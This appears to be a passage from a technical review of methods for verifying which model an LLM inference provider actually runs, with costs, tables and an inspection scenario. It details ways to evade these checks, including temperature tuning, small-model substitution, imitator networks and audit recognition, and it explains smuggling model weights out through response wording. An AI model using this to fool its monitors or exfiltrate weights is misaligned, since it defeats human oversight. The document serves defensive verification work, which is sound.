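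Karvonen and colleagues count one byte per number, but a bf16 activation takes two. Unless the provider rounds its numbers to 8 bits, the traffic for both methods would be twice their estimate.

### Tuning the temperature to pass a cross-entropy test

A verifier that can't get the seed can still measure how likely the claimed tokens are under the correct model. The cross-entropy of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. In the example above it is 0.71 for "tea", 0.81 for "coffee" and 2.71 for "soup". A degraded model produces unlikely tokens slightly too often, which raises the average cross-entropy. The verifier needs only the text and the sampling settings from the provider, but it needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens as with Token-DiFR to detect quantisation.

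The average cross-entropy also depends on the text. It is low for a list of consecutive numbers and high for a list of random numbers, even if the model generated both correctly.

A dishonest provider can defeat the test by lowering the temperature. Its degraded model then picks likely tokens more often, which brings the average back down. Karvonen and colleagues did this with 4-bit weights by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.89:

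| Run | Average cross-entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average cross-entropy, Qwen3-8B | Average shortfall, Llama 3.1 8B | Average shortfall, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4-bit weights, temperature 1 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 4-bit weights, temperature 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the cross-entropy test did little better than guessing after this change. Token-DiFR still caught the provider, because the wrong temperature only increases the shortfall.

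For Llama, the temperature tuning overshot, giving 0.46 when the five honest configurations all averaged 0.50 or 0.51. A verifier that also rejected unusually low scores might have caught this, but the classifiers flagged only higher scores. However, the provider could have tuned the temperature more carefully, and on Qwen3-8B the result was within the honest range of 0.37 to 0.38.

Two distributions can have the same average and still differ. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that first estimates and corrects for the provider's effective temperature, then compares the tail of the likelihoods.

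### Auditing public services at temperature zero

Greedy decoding uses no sampling noise, so the provider has none to share, and a customer can run Token-DiFR today on any service running an open-weight model. The shortfall is then the gap between the highest logit and the logit of the claimed token.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to test five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They first measured the average shortfall of four local versions, in bf16, in FP8, with an FP8 cache and with 4-bit weights. They then sent each company 2,000 prompts and scored about 500,000 tokens per company. Groq's average fell between those of the bf16 and FP8-cache versions, which is consistent with the near-bf16 service it advertised. SiliconFlow's average was close to that of the FP8 version, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more.

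Much of the difference for Cerebras and DeepInfra probably came from an older chat template (the fixed text that a server wraps around each message) with an older system prompt. A high score therefore shows that a provider is running something other than the verifier's specification, but not that its answers are worse.

These audits work well against honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could evade them by running the correct model only for greedy requests and a cheaper one for all others.

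### Log-probabilities and smuggled weights

Some checks use log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to its most likely next tokens. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check for Inference.net, a network of GPUs owned by strangers. The provider returns the top 20 log-probabilities for each token, which take 25 to 31 bytes after compression. The verifier recomputes them at ten random positions in the answer and compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, honest providers scored p-values above 0.999, an FP8 version about 0.15 and a 1-billion-parameter model about 0.006. Singh accepts only values of at least 0.95, because the FP8 version would have passed at the usual threshold of 0.05. The stricter threshold works because an honest provider's log-probabilities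 are nearly identical to the verifier's, but this also means the p-value is only a score and gives no false-alarm rate. Singh presents the check as safer than TOPLOC, which he says covers only the prompt, but TOPLOC also fingerprints the answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that neither method can show that the claimed model generated the text.

A customer without the weights can use log-probabilities to detect changes in a service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes sending the same prompt many times, requesting one token each time, and comparing the average log-probabilities with those from an earlier sample. Repetition is necessary because log-probabilities can vary between identical requests, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The customer then randomly regroups the two samples many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed.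 This test can detect a change, but it can't establish whether the original service ran the promised model.

A provider can also run token checks on its own servers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in the wording of responses. A separate trusted machine reruns a random sample of logged responses with the recorded seeds. A token can carry at most log₂ n bits, where n is the number of tokens the verifier would accept at that position. In their experiments, rounding left more than one plausible token at only about 2% of positions. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they estimate that the check cuts the amount of data an attacker can hide by more than 99.5%, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of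 about one. This estimate comes from 500 ordinary chat prompts per model, and they acknowledge that an attacker could search for prompts that leave more than one plausible token at more positions. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in the abstract but as 0.01% in their list of contributions. The method also assumes that the attacker can't reach the logs or the verifying machine and has no other way to send data out.

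## Finding the cheating that each check misses

In most tests described so far, the provider cheated without trying to evade the check. Every check misses some kinds of cheating, and a provider that knows how the verifier works can choose one of them.

### Text from a small model, activations from the claimed one

A provider can pass an activation-fingerprint check with text from a small model, because one prefill with the claimed model yields valid fingerprints for any text, even a page from a novel. Ong and colleagues list this among TOPLOC's limitations. A fingerprint proves that the claimed model produces these activations when it reads the text, which Karvonen and colleagues call reconstructability, but not that the model's own sampling produced the text, which they call generation authenticity. Commitments alone leave the same gap, and Baser and colleagues state that their commitment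 checks do not establish provenance.

The provider still has to run the prefill. If decoding one token with the claimed model costs 1, reading one token in a prefill costs 1/r, and writing one with the substitute costs c, the cheat costs c + 1/r per token. Karvonen and colleagues put r at 3 to 5, and Rinberg and colleagues at 3 to 10. The table shows how much the provider saves on a long answer to a short prompt. The last row assumes the substitute is an 8-bit copy of the claimed model that costs 54% as much to run, based on Solberg's figures of 366 tokens a second for the copy and 196 for the claimed model.

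| Substitute's cost (c) | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 70% | 80% |
| 25% | 42% | 55% | 65% |
| 54% (8-bit copy) | 13% | 26% | 36% |

Long prompts reduce the saving, because an honest provider must prefill the prompt too. For a 4,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, with r = 5 and c = 10%, the provider saves only about 21%.

A token check with a shared seed works against this cheat because it tests the text itself. Karvonen and colleagues' check caught a 4-bit copy of the claimed model within 1,000 tokens. They did not test a smaller model, but a much smaller one should agree with the claimed model even less often than the 4-bit copy does.

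The provider could try to repair the text by using the prefill to find the first token that the verifier would reject, replacing it, letting the small model continue from there, and repeating. But the result is the text that the claimed model would have written, so the customer gets what it paid for. The provider could save a little more by keeping wrong tokens within the verifier's tolerance, but rounding leaves few positions with more than one plausible token.

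Wang and colleagues propose a different defence for VeriLLM. The verifiers compute the next token from their own activations at some positions and compare it with the provider's. If the small model picked the right token 80% of the time, it would pass ten checks 11% of the time and thirty checks 0.1% of the time. With random sampling, the verifiers would also need the seed. VeriLLM's scheduler also feeds the claimed model one step at a time, which would remove the advantage of a single prefill.

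A customer without a seed or fingerprints can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, identifies one method among those it reviews, model equality testing, that works without the provider's help. The test compares about ten answers per prompt from the service with answers from the reference weights, and it detected various changes with a median probability of 77.4%. Another test, which Karvonen and colleagues describe, needs about 100 reference answers per prompt and still could not reliably recognise an 8-bit copy.

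### Honest speculative decoding

The repair procedure above is a form of speculative decoding, which many providers use openly. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it often makes generation two to three times as fast without changing the token probabilities. A provider that saves money this way has less reason to cheat by using a small model, although the savings are probably smaller on a busy server, where rejected tokens waste compute.

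Suppose the claimed model gives "tea", "coffee" and "soup" probabilities of 49%, 44% and 7%, as in the earlier example, and the small draft model gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. In the usual method, the server accepts a proposed "tea" with probability 49/70, or 70%, and a proposed "soup" with probability 7/10, also 70%. It always accepts "coffee", because the claimed model gives that token a higher probability than the draft model does. After a rejection, the server draws from the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely, which here means "coffee". "Tea" therefore comes up 70% × 70% = 49% of the time, "soup" 10% × 70% = 7%, and "coffee" the remaining 44%.

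An honest server that uses speculative decoding samples tokens with the right probabilities, but it uses its random numbers to propose and accept tokens, not to add noise to the claimed model's logits. To a verifier that runs Token-DiFR, it would look like a server with the wrong seed. In the extension that Karvonen and colleagues outline, the server labels each token as accepted, replaced, or added after all the proposals were accepted. The verifier then computes how likely each token is, given its label and the seed.

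The verifier should also check the labels. If the random number for "tea" called for a rejection, a dishonest server could record an acceptance and keep the draft's token. If it did this throughout, the answer would be the small model's text.

A server can avoid the labels by adding the shared noise to the claimed model's logits as usual and accepting a proposed token only if the claimed model picks the same one. The text then matches ordinary decoding, so the existing check works unchanged, though the server accepts somewhat fewer proposals. At temperature zero, speculative decoding already works this way.

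### Slight changes to the weights or the prompt

A provider may want to change what the model says, even if this saves no compute. It could fine-tune the model (train it a little further) or add a hidden instruction to the prompt. Ong and colleagues tested hidden instructions to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid discussing homelessness and poverty, or praise tacos. In the cases closest to passing, 95, 74 and 67 of the 128 exponents, respectively, differed from the verifier's, all above the threshold of 38. The taco instruction was short and came closest to the threshold, so a subtler edit could well pass, as some did in Baser and colleagues' tests.

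Ong and colleagues also expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect, but did not test this. Comparing complete sets of logits is more sensitive. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues ran sequences of three random tokens through the claimed model and altered copies of it, and summed the absolute differences between all the logits. The table gives the largest total for honest runs and the smallest for each alteration.

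| What differs from the reference | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size only (honest) | 4.08 | 10.91 |
| One training step on one text | 471 | 1,090 |
| Weight matrices cut from rank 2,048 to 2,047, a very slight compression | 833 | 7,223 |
| 8-bit weights | 3,499 | 8,746 |

Even one training step produced a total logit difference about a hundred times as large as the noise between honest runs. For Llama, the total was 471 across about 385,000 logits, an average of only 0.0012 per logit. But the honest runs differed only in batch size. Another GPU type or serving program would probably add more noise, and the tolerance of 15 to 20 that Pal and colleagues suggest might then reject honest providers.

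A Freivalds check in whole-number arithmetic catches any change to the weights that alters a product, but with rounding, a change can stay below the tolerance. A token check can miss fine-tuning that changes the answers on only one subject, because the tokens will match on everything else. A verifier that picks requests at random may need thousands of them to include one on that subject.

### A smaller network that imitates the final layer

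The small-model cheat would take less compute if the provider didn't need to run the claimed model for the prefill. The provider could train a small network to predict the claimed model's final hidden states and fingerprint those predictions. Ong and colleagues think this is unlikely to work, because a small model that reliably reproduced the large model's final activations would also match its performance, and small models are known to be less capable. They make an exception for undertrained large models.

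This argument is sound for complete hidden states, because a network that gets all 4,096 numbers nearly right for every token also gets the next-token probabilities nearly right. But TOPLOC compares only four numbers per token on average, with wide tolerances. A network could learn to predict the largest activations well enough to pass without matching the rest.

The imitator also needs to match the claimed model only on the requests the provider receives. If customers mostly ask about train times, the imitator does not need to match the model on mathematics. Even if it were as capable as the claimed model, an inspector who wants to know which model ran would still get a false answer.

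Activation-DiFR covers the whole hidden state, but the provider knows the projection matrix because it has to compute the fingerprint. If the matrix stays the same for months, the provider can train a network to predict only the fingerprint, which is about eight numbers per token. Using a new matrix for every request would prevent this, because the network could not be trained for that matrix in advance and would have to predict the full hidden state.

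Neither Ong and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues trained an imitator, so we don't know how well this cheat works. The closest evidence is from SVIP's developers, who trained an adapter against their own detector and found that the adapter sometimes succeeded. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) also warns that inference services could spoof model fingerprints.

Checks that recompute parts of the network are harder to fool this way, because the provider needs false activations that are consistent with each other under the claimed weights. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge such activations by gradient descent and by working backwards from a chosen output, but neither method got past their random path checks. These were only the most obvious strategies, and a determined provider might find better ones.

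### Honest service only where a check is likely

A provider can pass every temperature-zero audit by running the right model only for greedy requests. If 2% of its traffic is greedy, it still keeps 98% of its savings.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026), which proposes a way to identify models from single-token answers, distinguishes three levels of cheating. An oblivious provider substitutes a model without looking at the requests. A filtering provider recognises audit prompts, for example because someone has published them, and sends those to the genuine model. An emulating provider tries to reproduce the genuine model's answers on any prompt an auditor might use.

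Audits for discrimination face the same problem. A company can show the auditor an unbiased model and use a biased one for its customers, which Anchuri and colleagues call fairwashing. The company may have to change very few answers to pass. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers an auditor who compares how often a model decides in favour of two groups. With 200 people in each group, one changed decision moves that group's rate by half a percentage point, so a company that exceeds the permitted gap by one point can pass by changing two answers. One defence is to include questions whose answers the auditor has from another source, such as the company's public service.

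For inference, the simplest defence is for the verifier to choose which requests to check only after it has the answers, as in commit-and-audit. But if nobody else sets a sampling seed, a request with one could reveal that it came from the verifier, so ordinary customers should send seeds too.

Weak checks can still catch a cheating provider if they are random and the provider can't predict them. *IMMACULATE* considers a check that catches only 1% of false answers and never rejects honest ones. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, about 3,000 audits are enough to catch it with 95% probability. This calculation doesn't hold if the provider can recognise the audits, because it can then answer those requests honestly and cheat on others.

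### Check tokens that the provider can't recognise

Pal and colleagues propose hiding the check inside every request. Their method relies on private inference, in which the provider computes on data that it can't read. The provider can do this with fully homomorphic encryption, where one server computes directly on encrypted numbers. It can also use secure multi-party computation, where several servers each hold a random-looking share of every number, and a number can be recovered only by combining all its shares.

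The simpler of their two protocols works as follows:

1. A trusted party runs many sequences of three random tokens through the claimed model and publishes the logits.
2. The customer picks one of these sequences at random and inserts its three tokens at random positions in the prompt.
3. The customer also prepares an attention mask, a table that determines which tokens can draw on which. It lets the check tokens draw only on each other, and keeps the real tokens from drawing on them, so the answer does not change.
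4. The provider receives the prompt and the mask in encrypted form, runs the model, and returns encrypted logits for all positions.
5. The customer decrypts the logits, compares those of the check tokens with the published ones, and samples the next token itself.

A provider that used a cheaper model would have to use it for the check tokens too, because it can't tell them from the real ones. Its chance of guessing the positions of three check tokens mixed in with 100 real ones is about 1 in 177,000. The provider also can't see the temperature, because the customer does the sampling.

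The provider can do better by leaving some tokens out. If it skips one position at random, it avoids all three check tokens 97% of the time, though it saves only about 1% of the work. If it skips half the positions, it still escapes detection about 12% of the time on a single pass. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against using this protocol alone with multi-party computation, where the provider can see which numbers belong to the same position.

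Their other protocol also marks the real tokens. The customer adds one of 100 random patterns to the input vectors, and a small trained layer recovers the pattern from the final hidden states. On Llama 3.2 1B, the layer identified the pattern about 99% of the time, and the model predicted text as well as before.

The customer accepts only if it reads the pattern correctly at every position. If errors are independent, an honest provider would fail 72% of the time on a 128-token prompt. Allowing up to six errors would bring the failure rate below one in 2,000, but it would also let a provider skip a few tokens. Pal and colleagues got the best results with the same pattern on every token of a text. They argue that this doesn't weaken the check, but a provider might be able to replace a skipped token's result with a copy of another token's.

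The main obstacle is that private inference is slow. With multi-party computation on an A100 GPU, Llama 2 7B took 22 seconds to produce one token from an input of 131 tokens. This is about 15 times as fast as zkLLM but, per parameter and token, 30 to 40 times slower than FlashProve and Sable, which ran on newer GPUs. The check tokens add almost nothing to this time, so the method mainly suits customers who would pay for private inference anyway.

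### Customers who make an honest provider fail

Customers can cheat too. If the provider owes a refund or penalty after a failed check, a customer could search for prompts that make honest machines disagree. A rival provider might do the same to damage a competitor's reputation. Ong and colleagues call this unstable prompt mining. They suggest that some prompts could cause large rounding errors early in the computation, which then grow over a long answer. In their measurements, mantissa errors grew moderately with text length, because later tokens depend on more stored keys and values.

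*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* uses prompts crafted to amplify numerical differences at particular stages, such as prefill, decoding and caching. Someone could look for similar prompts to make a check fail.

For Token-DiFR, an ordinary request may be enough. Rounding changes the picked token when the two highest scores are almost equal. At temperature 1, the chance that they lie within a small distance δ of each other is approximately

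δ × (1 − Σ p_i²),

where p_i is the probability of token i. The sum Σ p_i² is also the chance that two independent draws give the same token. Karvonen and colleagues measured this indirectly with the wrong seed, which gave the same token 76–85% of the time on the two 8B models. For ordinary text, the factor in brackets is therefore about 0.15 to 0.24.

If a customer asks for a long string of random digits and the model considers all ten about equally likely, the factor rises to 0.9. An honest provider's tokens should then differ from the verifier's 4–6% of the time instead of 1%. For comparison, a provider using 4-bit weights differs on 7–8% of tokens in ordinary text. A customer who submitted only requests for random digits could therefore make an honest provider look suspicious.

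The verifier can correct for this, since it computes the probabilities anyway and can allow more disagreement where the factor is high. Ong and colleagues similarly suggest that TOPLOC could use the verifier's own run to predict how unstable an answer will be and set the tolerance accordingly. A penalty scheme could also use requests from many customers, so that no single customer decides what the provider is tested on. Exact whole-number arithmetic removes the problem, because an honest provider then passes on every prompt.

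### Work that nobody declares

Every check tests a claim about a particular computation. If an operator runs a second model without mentioning it, or a provider copies its customers' prompts and sells them, there is no claim to test, and all of their answers may still be correct.

An inspector can compare the declared work with what the hardware could have done. For example, Solberg's 8-bit server returned 366 tokens a second, or 31.6 million a day at full load. If an operator declares 20 million tokens a day for such a machine and all of them pass the check, they account for about 63% of its time. The machine may have been idle for the other nine hours, or it may have run something else.

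Even full accounts would not rule out cheating, because the checks verify results without measuring how long they took to compute. An operator that declares ordinary decoding could use speculative decoding with the shared noise, produce the same text two to three times as fast, and use the remaining time for something else. It could also declare the same request many times and compute it once. The inspector would need to have a good estimate of the fastest honest way to do the declared work and look for repeated requests.

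Chips that the agreement doesn't cover are even harder to detect. The wiring inspection in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's facility design could reveal an undeclared connection inside the building, but not a second building. To find that, an inspector would need other evidence, such as records of chip sales or electricity use.

Providers can also charge for work they didn't do. Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for these tokens without seeing them. The survey *From Models to Services* describes CoIn, a check in which the provider builds a hash tree from fingerprints of the hidden tokens. The customer can then check the number of tokens and test whether the hidden text is relevant to the question. In its developers' tests, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the inflated bills or invented reasoning. It needs the provider's cooperation,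 and the survey notes that tests of the visible text alone can't verify a bill.

### Cheats against checks

In the table, "tested" means someone has published an experiment, "argued" means there is a proof or reasoning but no experiment on this cheat, and "unknown" means there is neither. The Freivalds column is for a customer who checks every layer of every answer in whole-number arithmetic, as in Maverick.

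| Cheat | Freivalds check of every layer | Commit-and-audit | Activation fingerprint | Token check with shared seed | Hidden check tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model writes the text, claimed model supplies the activations | Caught (argued) | Caught if the audit also checks how the server picked tokens (argued) | Missed (argued) | Caught (argued) | Caught (argued) |
| Slight fine-tuning | Caught (argued) | Caught in opened layers (argued) | Unknown | Unknown | Caught on two small models (tested) |
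| Small prompt edit | Caught (argued) | Caught if the audit covers the edited tokens (argued) | Often missed by TOPLOC (tested) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Small network imitates the final layer | Caught (argued) | Simple forgeries caught (tested) | Unknown | Caught (argued) | Caught (argued) |
| Honest service only where a check is likely | Caught (argued) | Caught if the verifier chooses after the answer (argued) | Caught if every answer has a fingerprint (argued) | Missed if only greedy requests are checked (argued) | Caught (argued) |
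| Customer searches for prompts that make an honest provider fail | Impossible (argued) | Unknown | Unknown | Possible without a correction (argued) | Unknown |
| Undeclared work or hardware | Missed (argued) | Missed (argued) | Missed (argued) | Missed (argued) | Missed (argued) |

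## Choosing a check and working out its cost

A verifier can usually narrow the choice to one or two checks by answering five questions in this order:

1. Does the verifier hold the weights, or can a machine it trusts hold them?
2. Does the provider compute in whole numbers or in floating point?
3. Does the verifier have the same hardware and software as the provider?
4. Must the verifier judge each answer, or only the service as a whole?
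5. Will the provider share sampling seeds or record activations?

### Weights, arithmetic and hardware

A verifier without the weights can't rerun the model or prepare a Freivalds check. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that a commitment to the weights isn't enough, because an auditor can't use it to multiply the secret weights by a random vector. The auditor needs the weights, opened parts of them with evidence, or another kind of proof. A verifier without the weights can still use cryptographic proofs, or checks that a trusted party prepares in advance, such as SVIP's detector. *IMMACULATE* reduces the computation spent on proofs by requiring them only for randomly chosen requests. According to its analysis, a provider that cheats only to save money does best to commit to the logits its cheaper model produced, and an audit can then compare those with the claimed model's logits.

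A verifier that has the weights but no large GPU can use Freivalds checks, because it needs the weights only once, to prepare its secret vectors. These checks work best with whole numbers, where they don't have to allow for rounding error. If the provider serves in floating point and the verifier has a GPU, rerunning the computation is usually better, because the provider then sends at most a few bytes per token instead of megabytes.

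A verifier can test for exact equality if its GPU, software and kernels match the provider's and give repeatable results. Otherwise it needs a tolerance. Ong and colleagues expect TOPLOC to distinguish FP8 from bf16 reliably only when both sides use the same devices and attention routine.

The rerun also has to use the same number format as the original run, even if another format would be more accurate. When Ong and colleagues reran bf16 answers in fp32, with the tighter tolerances they had set for fp32, every honest answer failed, because bf16 rounds away digits that an fp32 check compares. But answers generated in fp32 passed a bf16 check.

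### Single answers, seeds and activations

Token-DiFR suits a customer who wants to know whether a service generally runs the right model, since detecting small deviations takes 10 to 20 answers of 500 tokens each. An activation fingerprint can detect a coarser model from a single answer. The verifier has to check every token of an answer to catch one false token.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend Token-DiFR as the default when the provider shares its seeds, and consider it sufficient in most situations. For critical uses, they would add Activation-DiFR to check the forward pass, while Token-DiFR checks the sampling. Activation-DiFR doesn't need the provider's sampling seeds, which makes it simpler for one verifier to check many servers.

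If the provider offers neither seeds nor activations, the customer can send greedy requests or use a cross-entropy test, but a dishonest provider can recognise the requests and can defeat the test by tuning the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues would prefer that providers adopt a common sampling procedure. Sampling code is only a few dozen lines long and rarely limits a server's speed, so a provider would lose little by switching.

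### The checks side by side

The figures in the table come from the developers of each method. They used different models and machines, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. The CommitLLM figures come from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and LambdaClass.

| Check | Provider's extra work | Evidence sent | Verifier's work | False alarms | Does the verifier need the weights? |
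|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof (Sable) | About 90 times ordinary 8-bit serving | 106–477 MiB per proof | 19 s on one processor core for 4,096 tokens | None if the provider runs the whole-number model | No |
| Freivalds check of every layer (Maverick) | No extra arithmetic | 13.8 MB per token for Qwen3-32B | Non-linear steps and attention, 8 tokens a second on a laptop | None in whole numbers | Once, to prepare |
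| Commit-and-audit (CommitLLM) | 12–14% during generation, plus the commitment | A short receipt per answer, and more in an audit | 1.3 ms per audited token, no GPU | Not reported | Once, to build a key |
| Trained detector (SVIP) | 1.7 ms per prompt | 4 KB per prompt | 5.6 ms per prompt | 3.0–4.4% of prompts | No, but a trusted party does |
| TOPLOC | 0.26 ms per token | 8 bytes per token | One prefill | None in the first tests, then 1 in 108,000 solutions in a public run | Yes |
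| Activation-DiFR | One small matrix product per token | 0.4–30 bytes per token | One prefill | The verifier chooses, 1% per batch in the tests | Yes |
| Token-DiFR | None | Nothing beyond the text | One prefill | The verifier chooses, 1% per batch in the tests | Yes |

### A budget for a billion tokens a day

Suppose a provider serves Llama 3.1 8B and generates a billion tokens a day. If each prompt and each answer is 500 tokens long, the provider handles two million requests a day.

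The amount of evidence ranges from nothing to petabytes a day. Token-DiFR adds no data. TOPLOC's fingerprints take 8 GB a day, or 93 KB a second. Sending the full final hidden states instead would take 8.2 TB a day, or 95 MB a second. The logits that *IMMACULATE* has providers record take at most about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models, or about 1 TB a day. Sending the result of every matrix product, as Maverick does, would take roughly 4 PB a day.

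Solberg's server generated 196 tokens a second from a model with 32 billion parameters in 16-bit arithmetic. A model a quarter of that size should generate about 800 tokens a second, so a billion tokens would take about 350 GPU-hours. If prefill is three to five times as fast, processing the prompts adds 70 to 115 GPU-hours. The service then keeps about 18 GPUs busy all day. This costs a little over $1,000 a day at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price Solberg's cost figures are based on.

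The verifier reruns the prompt and the answer together as one prefill. The last two columns of the table assume a 1% false-alarm rate per batch, with batches of 10,000 answer tokens in the first and one answer per batch in the second.

| Share of traffic rerun | Requests | GPU-hours a day | Cost a day | False alarms a day, batches of 10,000 tokens | False alarms a day, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
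| 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.14–0.23 | $0.35–0.60 | 1 | 20 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 1.4–2.3 | $3.50–6 | 10 | 200 |
| 10% | 200,000 | 14–23 | $35–60 | 100 | 2,000 |

Even the largest sample adds only 3 to 5% to the service's compute. The figure may be lower, because Solberg's 8-bit server processed a prompt about 24 times as fast as it generated text.

Work that the provider does for every token can use more GPU time than the reruns. If CommitLLM's recording slowed this service by 12 to 14%, it would add 42 to 49 GPU-hours a day, about two to three times as much as rerunning a tenth of the traffic. TOPLOC's fingerprints take 0.26 milliseconds per token, which would add 72 GPU-hours a day if the GPU had to wait for each one, though a separate processor could do much of that work.

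Disputes are likely to be the largest expense. If each false alarm takes someone half an hour to investigate, 2,000 a day take 1,000 hours of work, while the GPU time that produced them costs at most $60.

A verifier can avoid most of this by complaining only when at least six batches fail in a day. With 100 batches a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest provider would reach that limit on about one day in 1,900, or once in five years. A provider that used 4-bit weights everywhere would fail almost every batch. If it used them on only one server in twenty, and each batch came from a single server, about six batches a day would fail, including false alarms. The verifier would then complain on a little over half of all days, and almost certainly within a week.

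This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which they aren't if the provider's GPUs are missing from the verifier's calibration runs.

The verifier can also loosen the tolerance for each answer, but it will then miss more small cheats. At the rate Prime Intellect reported for its public run, checking 200,000 answers a day would produce about two false alarms instead of 2,000.

### After a mismatch

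A failed check is a reason to look more closely, starting with the cheapest step:

1. Check more of the same provider's traffic from the same period. A chance failure will rarely repeat.
2. Compare specifications. An outdated chat template or a different sampling rule can explain a persistent mismatch without any attempt to deceive.
3. Rerun the disputed answer on the provider's type of GPU, with the same software, kernels and batch. If the kernels give repeatable results, this settles the matter exactly.
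4. If the two sides can't agree on a machine for the rerun, or the weights are secret, demand a cryptographic proof.

The third step is possible only if the provider has logged the seed, the software versions and the other requests in the batch. Before the service starts, a verifier should therefore ask the provider to record this information and agree on how long the provider will keep it.

Some systems rely entirely on disputes for security. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that produces bit-for-bit identical results and accepts every answer by default. Anyone who doubts an answer can challenge it, a re-execution decides who is right, and a dishonest operator pays a penalty. Most answers are never rerun, so the service uses little more computation than ordinary inference. But people can only challenge answers they suspect, so someone still needs to rerun a random sample.

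A provider could also cheat and leave before a dispute ends. VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues, requires a deposit for each machine that joins and allows one appeal to a new group of verifiers. If a machine's owner withdraws, the deposit stays locked for a fixed period, so a late verdict can still cost the owner money.

A verifier can also escalate proofs in stages. The library behind *Seal, Then Sample* splits the computation into chunks and proves a random selection of them. The lowest setting still proves the anchors that tie the computation to its input and output, and the highest proves every chunk. A verifier could start with a few chunks and ask for the rest only if something looks wrong.

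If Solberg's proving times shrink in proportion to the model and the text, proving one disputed answer from an 8-billion-parameter model, with a prompt and answer of 1,000 tokens, would take about 5.5 seconds of GPU time and cost less than half a cent. But an honest floating-point answer may not match the whole-number model that the proof covers, so for most services today the exact rerun is the last step available.

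### An inspector in a data centre

Suppose two states agree on limits for large AI systems, and an inspector must check whether a data centre ran the workloads its operator declared. The operator won't give the inspector its weights or its customers' prompts, so the weights must be kept on a machine that both sides trust.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, calls this machine a trusted cluster, meaning a small group of chips that both sides can physically secure. The paper lists building one as an open problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same requirement as "a tall order".

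Inside the cluster, the inspector reruns a random sample. For inference, Baker and colleagues propose rerunning randomly chosen prompts. For training, the inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and repeats the training between them. Baker and colleagues say the inspector has to establish that a declaration is both faithful, meaning that running the declared workload gives the claimed results, and unique, meaning that nobody could practically have produced the declaration without running that workload. A rerun tests only whether the declaration is faithful.

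The operator's own code is a particular danger because the inspector reruns it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a program that switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. The rerun makes the same switch, so the results agree. The inspector therefore has to examine the code too, but only for tricks that activate on the sampled prompts, which is easier than proving that the code contains no tricks.

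**Showing that the logs are complete.** A random sample is only useful if the operator can't leave workloads out of the records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that records a hash of everything that enters or leaves the building:

1. The device sits just inside the point where the encryption used on the internet ends, so it handles readable traffic.
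2. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers to which both sides contribute. Each side commits to its number before either reveals one, so neither can steer the result.
3. It sends packets out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals little.
4. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector, through an optical fibre with a passive splitter. The splitter gives the operator a copy of the light signal, which lets it confirm that nothing but hashes reaches the inspector.

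Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching records to the trusted cluster. The operator can't omit a reply, because the inspector already has that reply's hash. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random picks will catch it with probability 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96%.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They estimate that a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months. The hashes don't cover work whose results stay inside, and the design depends on physical monitoring to rule out other connections.

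The operator has to keep the records until the inspector has chosen which ones to check. Baker and colleagues estimate that this adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference, so the main obstacle is privacy. Prompts can contain medical data or state secrets, and some customers use services that promise to store nothing. One remedy is for the inspector to choose from the hashes without seeing the data, so that the operator can then delete the other records. The inspector shouldn't choose while the requests are still running, because the operator could change its later computations in response.

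An inspector has more reason than a customer to insist that reruns match exactly, because a tolerance for mismatches leaves room to smuggle data out in the wording of answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a token check with shared seeds still lets about 0.1 bits per token leak. In the worst case, where an attacker controls every answer, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

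Exact reruns are possible if the agreement sets the rules in advance. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles and a remedy for each. The operator must record its random seeds, and the rerun must repeat whole batches. The arithmetic must use integers, and sums that grow too large must wrap around, because capping them at the largest value makes the result depend on the order of addition. With 8-bit numbers from −128 to 127, capping turns (127 + 50) − 50 into 77, while 127 + (50 − 50) is 127. With wrapping, both give 127. Both sides must also round divisions the same way. The last obstacle is faulty hardware, which is rare enough that the inspector can repeat any computation with a large discrepancy.

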